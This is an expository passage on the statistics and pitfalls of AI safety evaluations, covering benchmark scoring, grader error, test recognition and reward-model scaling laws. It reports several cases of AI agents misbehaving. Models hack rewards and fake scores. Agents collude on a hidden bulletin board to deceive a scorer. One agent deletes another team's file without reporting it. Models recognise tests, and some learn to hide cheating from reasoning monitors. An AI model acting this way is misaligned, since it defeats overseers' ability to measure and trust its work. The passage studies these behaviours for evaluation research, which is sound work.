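*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes benchmarks that avoid the problem by using fresh material. One is LiveBench, which takes its questions from recent sources and scores the answers objectively. But when a test is refreshed, scores from different months may not be comparable unless the researcher keeps some private items in every version or reruns the old models.

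A benchmark's age is a weak guide to whether its scores are still informative. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 benchmarks in which the top models' scores had bunched together on 54.5% of those more than five years old and 42.9% of those less than two years old. Scores can bunch because of contamination or simply because models have improved, so bunching alone isn't evidence of contamination.

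### Known and unknown risks

Varying the prompts for one familiar failure still leaves other failures untested. Yu and colleagues sorted their 210 benchmarks using the Rumsfeld matrix, a risk-management grid that separates risks by whether people are aware of them and whether people understand them.

| Kind of risk | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known known: documented and monitored | 170 (81%) | A fixed list of jailbreak prompts |
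| Known unknown: expected, but in an unclear form | 33 (16%) | An automatic search for new jailbreaks |
| Unknown known: documented elsewhere but overlooked in safety tests | 5 (2%) | Errors on data unlike the training data |
| Unknown unknown: unforeseen | 2 (1%) | Herding among groups of agents |

Which row a benchmark belongs in depends on when it was written. One of the two benchmarks in the last row used questions written by a language model and found unexpected behaviour, including sycophancy. A sycophancy test written today would go in the first row, because sycophancy is now a known failure. Regulators and developers need many fixed tests of known failures, but too few researchers are looking for other failures.

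The review's other main criticism is of how the benchmarks are scored. Pass-or-fail rates are the main or only result for 166 of them (79%), so an insult and usable instructions for a weapon can each count as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks grade severity, and only 14 give a principled reason for their grades, such as earlier research, an industry standard or a usage policy.

Yu and colleagues found the benchmarks through a keyword search and kept adding more until new batches showed no new patterns. This is a sensible way to discover what problems exist, but it doesn't produce a random sample. They treat the counts as indicative, but a majority as large as 81% would probably still be a majority in a different search.

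### Weighting failures by how common the requests are

A benchmark usually contains as many prompts about each danger as its designers chose to write, whatever users actually ask. Yu and colleagues propose a correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries that are of this kind.

They illustrate it with Claude 3 Haiku, using refusal rates from a benchmark called AIR 2024 and the share of each kind of request in WildChat. The last two rows of their main table don't follow from the formula. With the refusal rates printed there, the products are 0.0015 for violence and 0.0090 for sexual content, but the table gives 0.0115 and 0.0012. The appendix shows why: the main table has swapped both the refusal rates and the results for these two categories. With the rates from the appendix, the calculation is:

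| Category | Refusal rate | Share of queries | Product | Unrefused requests per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.000011 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.000069 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.848 | 0.0079 | 0.0012 | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 0.0593 | 0.0115 | 11,500 |

The mistake makes violence look like the largest source of exposure, when sexual content is almost ten times as large. The general point still holds, because the products differ by a factor of about a thousand, compared with about nine for the failure rates.

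Yu and colleagues write that the weighting preserves the ranking of models. This is true within one category, where every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same number, but the ranking can change when the categories are added together. In their data, Claude 3 Opus refused an average of 85% of requests across the four categories, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 refused 83%. Adding up the weighted failure rates gives about 20,000 unrefused requests per million for Opus and 13,700 for Llama, because Opus refused fewer requests for sexual content.

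The formula has serious limits as a measure of risk. WildChat's users may not resemble another product's users, and real requests in a category may be milder than the benchmark's. More importantly, frequency doesn't measure severity. Eleven bad conversations about self-harm could matter more than thousands of explicit stories. Requests for help with a biological weapon are so rare that the formula's product would be close to zero, and the people who send them won't be choosing queries at random. For such dangers, the unweighted failure rate is more useful.

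Yu and colleagues do add severity in two further examples. In the first, they estimate what copyright failures might cost a company whose model answers 3.6 million queries a year:

1. About 1% of queries, or 36,000, try to get around the model's safeguards.
2. GPT-4 Turbo fails on 0.6% of those, or 216.
3. About 0.2% of the failures lead to legal action, which is 0.43 cases a year.
4. At typical damages of $31,591, the expected cost is about $13,600 a year.

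The same steps give about $1.25 million with their high-severity figure of $2.9 million per case. The 1% in the first step is probably too high, because it is the share for all attempted jailbreaks, not just those about copyright. An estimate like this is useful mainly for showing which factor most needs better data.

The second example is about American teenagers who discuss suicide attempts with a chatbot. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses in 12.5% of cases, but the estimated potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of that difference comes from the assumption that ChatGPT has 59% of the users and Claude has 3%. A regulator deciding which product to inspect first might want the harm estimate, but the failure rates would be more useful to a parent choosing between the two.

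### Two models that tie on an index

Averaging many benchmarks is another way to get variety, but the benchmarks may all leave out the same thing. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie. When Epoch gave both models tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees, neither model met that standard, and Astra's average was 17 points lower than Fable's (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

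A single overall score can hide different strengths, which may be part of the explanation. For the previous versions, Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores of 166 for Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed 164 to 167 in software engineering.

The kind of task also affects whether a result holds elsewhere. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that benchmarks favour work that is easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Epoch's tasks also required models to gather context and use judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A benchmark that supplied a working experiment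 and tested only the analysis would have missed this.

The 17-point gap should not carry too much weight. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the October round had 11 tasks. On a set that small, one model would lead by 18 points if it fully completed two tasks that the other failed completely and they scored the same on the rest. The tasks also came from a single employer, so they were realistic but not very varied. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had both scored 65% in that round.

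These are measurements of capability, but the same kind of difference could go undetected in a safety index. Two models with equal average scores on short, easily graded prompts might behave very differently on tasks that take hours and where nobody has specified what counts as a violation.

### When a narrow source is good enough

More varied data makes it harder to tell where and why a model fails. If 1,000 queries are spread evenly over 100 combinations of topic, language and user, each combination gets ten. If the model fails on three of ten in one combination and one of ten in another, the difference could easily be luck. Even with more data, a failure that appears only in long medical conversations in Swahili could be due to the length, the subject, the language or some mixture of them. To find the cause, a researcher needs a narrower test in which only one of these changes.

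Narrow data can also be the only data available. Steinhardt would accept MNIST in a world without image benchmarks, and the same reasoning applies to any failure known only from anecdotes. If nobody had counted how often the failure occurs, fifty hand-written conversations in one language would be a real advance, as long as the researchers state the language and the kind of conversation. Once the failure shows up reliably in that data, it makes sense to vary the factor most likely to matter in deployment. For a chatbot that might be the language, and for an agent it is more likely to be the number of steps.

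## Separating signal from noise, grader error and changed behaviour under test

A test can measure the right property on varied data and still produce a wrong number. Chance affects which items the test contains and which answers the model gives, graders make mistakes, and a model may behave differently because someone is testing it. Collecting more data reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't fix a bad grader or keep the model from recognising the test.

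### Sampling error

Suppose that model A fails on 20 of 500 items, or 4%, and model B fails on 30 of 500 different items, or 6%. If the two failure rates are p₁ and p₂ and each model gets n items, the standard error of the difference is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

The standard error of the gap is about 1.4 percentage points. The 95% interval is the observed gap of 2 points plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or −0.7 to 4.7 points. Model A could therefore be much safer than model B or slightly less safe.

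To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size, a researcher needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

items per model, which comes to about 1,860. (The 0.84 is what sets the chance at 80%.) Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number.

This problem predates chatbots. *evalci* (2026), which describes a Python library for such calculations, cites a 2020 study by Dallas Card and colleagues, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. The study showed that many standard test sets for language processing were too small to detect the improvements that papers claimed. Two runs of the same model can also differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

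Giving both models the same items often makes it easier to tell which is safer. Suppose A and B take the same 500 items, A fails 20, B fails 30, and 15 of the items are failed by both. Then A alone fails 5 items and B alone fails 15. If the models were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so there is reasonable evidence that A is safer. If both models failed only 5 of the same items, the split would be 15 to 25, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 15% of the time. Outsiders can do this calculation only if the developer publishes the result for each item.

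### Repeated runs of the same scenario

Realistic scenarios for agents are expensive to build, so researchers often write a few dozen and run each one many times. Runs of one scenario tend to come out alike, and a repeat therefore adds less information than a new scenario would. If there are m scenarios with k runs each, the number of independent runs that would carry the same information is

mk / [1 + (k − 1)ρ],

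where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. It is 0 if those runs are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if every run of a scenario gives the same result. With a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives:

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 91 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 99 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 167 |
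| 500 | 1 | 500 | 500 |

Going from 10 runs per scenario to 100 takes ten times as much computing time and adds almost no information. Doubling the number of scenarios and halving the runs per scenario takes no more computing time and is much more useful, though someone has to write the extra scenarios.

Treating the 500 runs in the second row as independent gives a standard error less than half the true one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to calculate clustered standard errors, which account for dependence between runs. According to *evalci*, these can be more than three times as large as the standard errors researchers usually report. If they are three times as large, 900 runs provide only as much information as 100 independent runs.

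Cheating by agents can be heavily concentrated in particular tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, one of METR's task collections, and more than 43 times as often on another, RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually cheated in every run. The difference may be because the RE-Bench tasks let the model see the entire scoring function. An average cheating rate over both collections would depend mostly on how many tasks came from each.

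Agents that can communicate are not independent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six frontier models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. One agent cheating early could therefore change the result for much of a network, so the error bar depends more on the number of networks than on the number of agents.

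Evaluators may not know that their agents are in contact. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a July 2026 cybersecurity test with roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

### Errors by the grader

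Two numbers describe how well a grader works. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. Suppose that a model fails 1% of the time, and that the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.98. On 10,000 outputs, the expected results are:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
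| Acceptable outputs | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The observed failure rate is 2.9%, almost three times the true rate, and 69% of the flags are false. The grader is correct about 98% of the time, but acceptable outputs are so common that even a small error rate on them produces more false flags than there are real failures.

Epidemiologists have the same problem with medical tests for rare diseases, and they correct for it with

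true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, this is (0.0288 − 0.02) / 0.88, or 1%. When failures are this rare, a small error in the estimated specificity changes the corrected rate a lot. Using a specificity of 0.975 instead of 0.98 would give 0.4%, and using 0.985 would give 1.6%. To estimate specificity to within half a percentage point, researchers would have to check the grader's verdicts on about 3,000 acceptable outputs. The same errors matter much less when failures are common. If the true rate were 30%, the corrected rates would be 29.6% and 30.4%.

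For a rare failure, having people recheck everything the grader flags usually takes less work. In the example, they would read 288 outputs and find the 90 real failures among them. They would still miss the 10 failures that the grader passed. A random check of 500 passed outputs has about a 60% chance of containing none of those 10, so a better way to estimate sensitivity is to mix known failures into the outputs being graded and count how many the grader catches.

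A second grader can either catch more failures or reduce false flags, depending on how the verdicts are combined. Suppose two graders like the one in the example make independent errors. Flagging an output when either grader objects, as Stewart and colleagues did, would catch 99 of the 100 failures but produce 392 false flags. Flagging an output only when both object would catch 81 failures and produce about 4 false flags. Two language models probably make many of the same mistakes, so adding a second one would have smaller effects in practice.

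Grader error also distorts comparisons. If one model fails 1% of the time and another 3%, the measured rates with this grader will be 2.9% and 4.6%, so a threefold difference looks like a factor of 1.6. If the grader makes more mistakes on one model's writing style than on the other's, grader error can even reverse which model appears to fail more often.

#### Programs as graders

Programs used in place of a language model can also make grading errors. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes 8,993 model-written tasks in which model-written code decides whether an answer cheated successfully. People who checked the tasks found that 88% of those that allowed cheating worked reliably as intended, but only 64% of those meant to make cheating impossible did. The researchers therefore based their results mainly on the tasks that allowed cheating.

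A model can also exploit the program. In one of METR's examples, o3 wrote a script that returned a trivial program for every problem and always printed an accuracy of 100%. NIST, the US standards agency, advises evaluators to consider such loopholes, because models may have learned to exploit them during training. When a model does exploit them, the error rate measured on ordinary outputs is too low. A grader might wrongly pass one ordinary answer in a thousand, but a model that looks for the flaw could trigger it every time.

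METR acknowledged that it might have missed some of o3's cheating on HCAST. Missed cases matter more for the 0.7% rate than for the task on which o3 always cheated, because a few could change such a low rate a lot.

### Whether the number moves when it should

A measurement can be precise and still have little to do with the model. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a neural network's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones. This erased everything the network had learned, so its maps should have changed completely. With some popular methods, the maps barely changed because they mostly traced the edges of objects in the image.

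John Hewitt and Percy Liang developed a similar control for probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A probe is a small model trained to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal activity. Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random label and trained a probe to predict the labels. Since the labels meant nothing, a probe could succeed only by memorizing them. A score of 95% on parts of speech is weak evidence that the network represents them if a probe also scores 92% on random labels, but much better evidence if it scores only 60% on random labels.

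For behavioural tests, the modern equivalent is a planted flaw, like Canale's backdoor. Researchers can take a single model and train several copies:

| Copy | Extra training | Expected score on a sound test of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | None | The baseline rate |
| Placebo | Ordinary honest examples | About the baseline rate |
| Mild flaw | The same number of examples, a tenth of which involve cheating | Above the baseline |
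| Strong flaw | The same number of examples, half of which involve cheating | Higher still |

If the strong flaw doesn't change the score, a low score on a normal model isn't reassuring. If the placebo raises the score as much as the mild flaw does, the test may respond to any extra training. The study that used the 8,993 tasks included part of this check. Training models to cheat where it would do minor harm led to a large increase in successful cheating where it would do serious harm, so the study's measure does respond to a known change. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) also covers trials of models with known flaws, in its discussion of whether deception could have distorted the results of an alignment audit.

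A measurement should also stay the same when something irrelevant changes. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in llms* presents a four-scenario test and finds that the results are highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt. If harmlessly rewording the prompt changes the rate by more than the difference between two models, one version of the prompt is not enough to rank them. It is better to average over several wordings and report the spread of the results.

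Sometimes the effect of wording is itself worth measuring. Vaid showed agents the same cheat by a teammate and changed only the label on it, so any difference between the groups must come from the label or from chance. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, and most still copied one labelled as rejected. The second result suggests that catching cheats isn't enough to stop other agents copying them if those agents can still see them.

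#### Choosing the baseline

A score also needs a baseline, and developers have some freedom in choosing it. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, complains that Google compared its new model with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that the new model always came out ahead. He thinks sycophancy is the clearest case. Even if each comparison is accurate, the overall impression could be wrong. Developers could avoid this by naming the baseline before they run the tests, or by reporting results for every recent model on every measure.

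### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse than it otherwise would. It might behave worse, for example, if it treats a simulated break-in as a puzzle it is supposed to solve. This makes it hard to guess whether the measured risk is too high or too low.

According to thezvi, Gemini 4 Argon recognises that it is being tested much more often than earlier Gemini models did, and there is evidence both for and against this affecting the results. In one case, Argon considered hijacking a compiler, the software that turns code into a working program. It wrote that if it did, "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper", and told itself not to. The developers want this behaviour, but the reason is worrying because it doesn't show what Argon would do if it didn't expect to appear in a paper.

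Researchers can count how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test, but the count is difficult to interpret. Suppose a model mentions a test in 20% of runs, and cheats in 2% of those and 10% of the rest, for an overall rate of 8.4%. The 10% figure is a sound estimate of the rate in real use only if the two groups of runs are otherwise alike and the model never recognises a test without mentioning it. Neither condition is likely to hold, because the scenarios that look most like tests may also be the ones in which cheating is hardest, and the written reasoning need not include everything the model has recognised.

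Researchers can get better evidence from an experiment that randomly assigns runs to two versions of each scenario, one with the usual giveaways, such as invented company names and suspiciously tidy files, and one without them. Suppose the model mentions tests less often in the realistic version. If it also cheats more, recognising the test was probably reducing its cheating. If it cheats at the same rate, the original score is easier to trust. Researchers can also remove giveaways by using real conversations, as OpenAI does to simulate deployment, though these are harder to obtain for long tasks.

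### Indicators spoiled by training

Developers often monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. If they also penalize those signs in training, the model can avoid the penalty by cheating less or by writing about it less, and the monitor will flag less cheating in both cases.

Google published an example when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, introduced the company's approach, and the details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run that was not part of any production model, Google had accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

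| Measure | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Frequency of terms related to cheating in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with cheating | Up 26% |
| Share of cheats that the reasoning did not mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who monitored only the language would have reported that open discussion of shortcuts had fallen by 61%, and might have concluded that the model had become more honest. The other two measures suggest the opposite. Suppose there were 100 cheats at the start and cheating rose in line with the features of the solutions, to 126. Silent cheats would then have risen from 11 to 46, while cheats mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen only from 89 to 80. These figures are rough because the features are an indirect sign of cheating, but silent cheating probably increased about fourfold.

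As a control, Google also did a comparable run without the penalty on the written reasoning. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty is the most likely cause of the fall. But there was only one small run of each kind, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models.

According to a passage that thezvi quotes, Google avoids training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. This rule is sensible but doesn't fully protect the indicator. thezvi points out that monitoring is also getting harder because models can do more without writing out their reasoning, and that indirect training pressure may contribute. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety says developers might inadvertently train models to hide from monitors, a problem he describes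 as mainly theoretical until recently.

Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. A monitor that works well on one model may therefore work badly on another, so researchers need to test it on each. Cheng noted in October 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at controlling its reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the benchmark for it did not exist yet.

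The best protection is to keep at least one indicator entirely out of training and compare it with the others. In Google's case, the features of the solutions served as that indicator. When the words in the reasoning and the features of the solutions moved in opposite directions, at least one of them had clearly stopped tracking the behaviour.

### Which gaps on a cheating leaderboard are real

In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests. Its reward hacking score, reported for 20 models, is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal adds that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was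 still using, and finished without reporting it.

With 25 scenarios, a model that cheats in every run of one scenario and never in the others scores 4%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, so a single scenario could account for almost all of its score. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%, the same as a model that cheated in one in five runs of a single scenario and never in the others.

Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. If this is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the test is as informative about that model as 140 independent runs. The table uses 140 runs for every model, then repeats the calculation for the worst case, in which all runs of a scenario give the same result and the test is only as informative as 25 independent runs. A gap needs to be about twice its standard error to be distinguishable from chance.

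| Models and scores | Gap in points | Standard error, 140 runs | Standard error, 25 runs | Does the gap stand out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%), GPT-6.2 Sol (1.1%) | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.7 | No |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%), Claude Opus 5.5 (4.1%) | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.3 | Not quite |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (4.1%), Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) | 3.9 | 2.8 | 6.7 | No |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%), Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) | 7.2 | 2.4 | 5.7 | Only with 140 |
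| Claude Opus 5.5 (4.1%), Claude Opus 5 (14.1%) | 10.0 | 3.4 | 8.0 | Only with 140 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (18.6%), Grok 4.7 (50.9%) | 32.3 | 5.4 | 12.7 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 (50.9%), Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) | 11.9 | 5.9 | 13.9 | Barely, with 140 |

The scores therefore separate models that seldom cheat from models that cheat in about half of runs or more, but they don't support an exact ranking among the highest scores. The interval for Opus 5.5 shows that the worst case is too pessimistic for that model, but results for models that cheat more often could be more strongly clustered.

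These calculations treat the models as if they had faced different scenarios. They faced the same ones, so a direct comparison could be more precise, and Faisal reports that Gray Swan publishes its data for each model and environment. But 20 models make 190 pairs, so testing every pair at the usual 5% threshold would show about nine or ten apparent differences even if all the models were equally likely to cheat.

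The low scores are also some evidence that the grader rarely flags honest runs by mistake. If it wrongly flagged 2% of them, a model that never cheated would score about 2%. Astra scored 0.8%, which suggests that false flags are rarer than that, at least on Astra's runs. The score doesn't show how many cheats the grader missed. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which stops models from learning them in training, but a model may still recognise that it is being tested.

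Cheating rates were quite different on another test, the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench. According to IT Brew, Opus 5.5 had a cheating probability of 11% and Grok had one of 78%. Opus 5.5 cheated far less than Grok on both tests. Since the tests use different scenarios, that is good evidence that it is less prone to cheating. But each model's rate differed between the tests, so neither percentage should be read as the rate a customer would see. Mazeika also says that instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes reduce cheating, so the rate depends partly on what the customer writes in the prompt.

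Agents get chances to cheat many times a day in ordinary work, so Gray Swan's target for the cheating rate is "very close to 0%", as quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The current test is too small to confirm that a model has reached this target. A model that never cheated in the equivalent of 140 independent runs could still have a true cheating rate of about 2%.

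## Example: how much human feedback a harder task needs

A reward model learns from comparisons that people supply, and one question in the 2021 call was how quickly the number of comparisons must grow as tasks get harder. Steinhardt suggested building a series of increasingly complex tasks and measuring how much feedback a system needs on each before people reliably approve of the results. Complexity could mean, for example, the number of possible actions or the size of the network needed to do the task well.

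He also asked what happens when the reward model is slightly wrong. Small errors might barely reduce the policy's performance, or the policy might exploit them and perform much worse as a result. A more capable policy might be better at exploiting them.

### A model in place of human judges

It is expensive to answer these questions with real people, because each point on a curve requires many judgements and a curve requires many points. Researchers therefore often use a program whose preferences they can look up. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, did this for reinforcement learning from preferences, with artificial teachers that made various kinds of irrational choices. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, did it for language models:

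1. Take a large, finished reward model and treat its scores as the truth. This is the gold model.
2. Sample pairs of answers and have the gold model choose the better one in each pair.
3. Train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on those choices.
4. Optimize a policy against the proxy.
5. Score the policy's answers with both models as the optimization proceeds.

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. Both scores rose at first, but the gold score later leveled off and fell while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this over-optimization.

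They optimized in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged, draws n answers from it and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

### Distance from the starting model

To compare different amounts of optimization, Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved from the starting model. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over answers from the new policy, of

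log(probability under the new policy ÷ probability under the starting model).

The divergence is 0 if the policy hasn't changed. It is log 100, or about 4.6, if the new policy always gives an answer that the starting model gave 1% of the time. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for 10 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000.

### The 2022 laws

Gao and colleagues wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence and found that these formulas fit the gold score R, measured from the starting model's average:

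best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes how quickly the answers improve at first, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors catch up. Each method has its own values. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the scores are:

| KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
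| 4 | 2 | 1.20 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 5 | 0 |

At a divergence of 25, the improvement is all gone. Halving β would double the highest gold score and move the peak to a divergence of 25. In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the proxy got larger, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak for proxies of different sizes.

They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score.

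#### When small errors become large losses

The effect of an error in the proxy depends on the kind of error. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus random noise, and that the gold score and the noise follow bell curves of equal width. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, only 1 point above average on the gold model. Noise of this kind makes the real gain smaller than it appears, but choosing answers with higher proxy scores doesn't make them worse on average.

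Something else has to go wrong for the gold score to fall, and Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that the policy moves towards answers unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, for example, a proxy may keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps. An error that hardly matters for ordinary answers can then make the policy's answers much worse.

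The results gave little support to Steinhardt's worry about more capable policies. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same divergence and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Gao and colleagues warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They expected their laws might break down once models could do so.

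#### The missing law for data

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons. Proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. Beyond that, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimization. Using four times as many comparisons gave a large improvement, but going through the same comparisons four times gave none, so the improvement came from new information rather than extra training. However, the coefficients did not follow a clean pattern as the data grew, so for four years the field had no law for the amount of feedback, although it had one for optimization.

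### The September 2026 law

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed such a law. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence the policy is allowed, the gain in gold score grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The reasoning starts from the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. Suppose that a fraction p of these are relevant to a new prompt. The data then provide information about at most 2pM possible answers, and even a perfect learner can't expect to do better than picking the best of them. If the gold scores of answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of m answers is about σ√(2 log m) above average. The limit on divergence works in a similar way, because a policy with a budget of K can be about as selective as someone choosing the best of e^K answers. The smaller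 of the two limits applies:

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Aouad and colleagues also proved that a suitable set of comparisons can come within a constant factor of this limit, even if the labels are noisy.

The logarithm and the square root together make extra data worth very little. If data is the limit and we ignore the constants, the law gives:

| Comparisons | log M | Gain relative to 10,000 comparisons |
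|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.87 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 1.12 |
| 1 million | 13.8 | 1.22 |
| 100 million | 18.4 | 1.41 |
| 10 million billion | 36.8 | 2.00 |

Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million therefore multiplies the gain by only about 1.4. Even a gain 20% larger than the one from 10,000 comparisons would take about 575,000.

The policy must also be allowed to move further as the number of comparisons grows. If K stayed at 9.2, the formula would give no benefit from more than 10,000 comparisons. If K grew faster than log M, the policy would risk over-optimizing. Best-of-n sampling would need about 270 million answers per prompt to reach a K of 18.4, so in practice a developer would have to train the policy instead.

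#### The experiment

The gold model was a 70-billion-parameter Llama reward model, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, sampled 600 answers to each from a fixed model and paired them up, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 comparisons and the full set. They then tried best-of-n sampling with each proxy on 128 new prompts, using up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest gold score.

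For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. Reweighting the sampled answers to imitate reinforcement learning gave a similar result, as did adding enough noise to change a third of the labels.

This is strong evidence that returns diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost as well (99.0%), and slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the larger proxies, the square root fitted better when the labels were noise-free.

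The fitted curves have the form a + b√log M, but the table above leaves out the constant a. It is probably negative, since proxies trained on very little data are almost useless. If the curve were −1 + 0.6√log M, for example, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million would nearly double the gain, from 0.82 to 1.58. The factor of 1.4 is therefore best read as the simple theory's prediction. Also, 100 million comparisons is more than 300 times the largest number tested. Still, even a doubling would be a small improvement for 10,000 times as much data.

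Each prompt also had 300 comparisons, so larger datasets covered more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of more comparisons from the benefit of more varied prompts. A developer who collected another million comparisons on the same prompts might gain even less than the law predicts.

### Better comparisons instead of more

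The theory assumes that researchers choose the pairs without knowing anything about the scores. They can do better by choosing pairs where learning the person's preference would be informative. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested this at Google DeepMind on a 9-billion-parameter model, with a much larger reward model simulating the human choices. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 answers. A hundred small networks then predicted which answer in each pair the simulated person would prefer, and the system asked about the pair they disagreed on most. When the task was to label the sentiment of a comment, comparing "positive" with "Neutral." was useful, but comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." gave little information.

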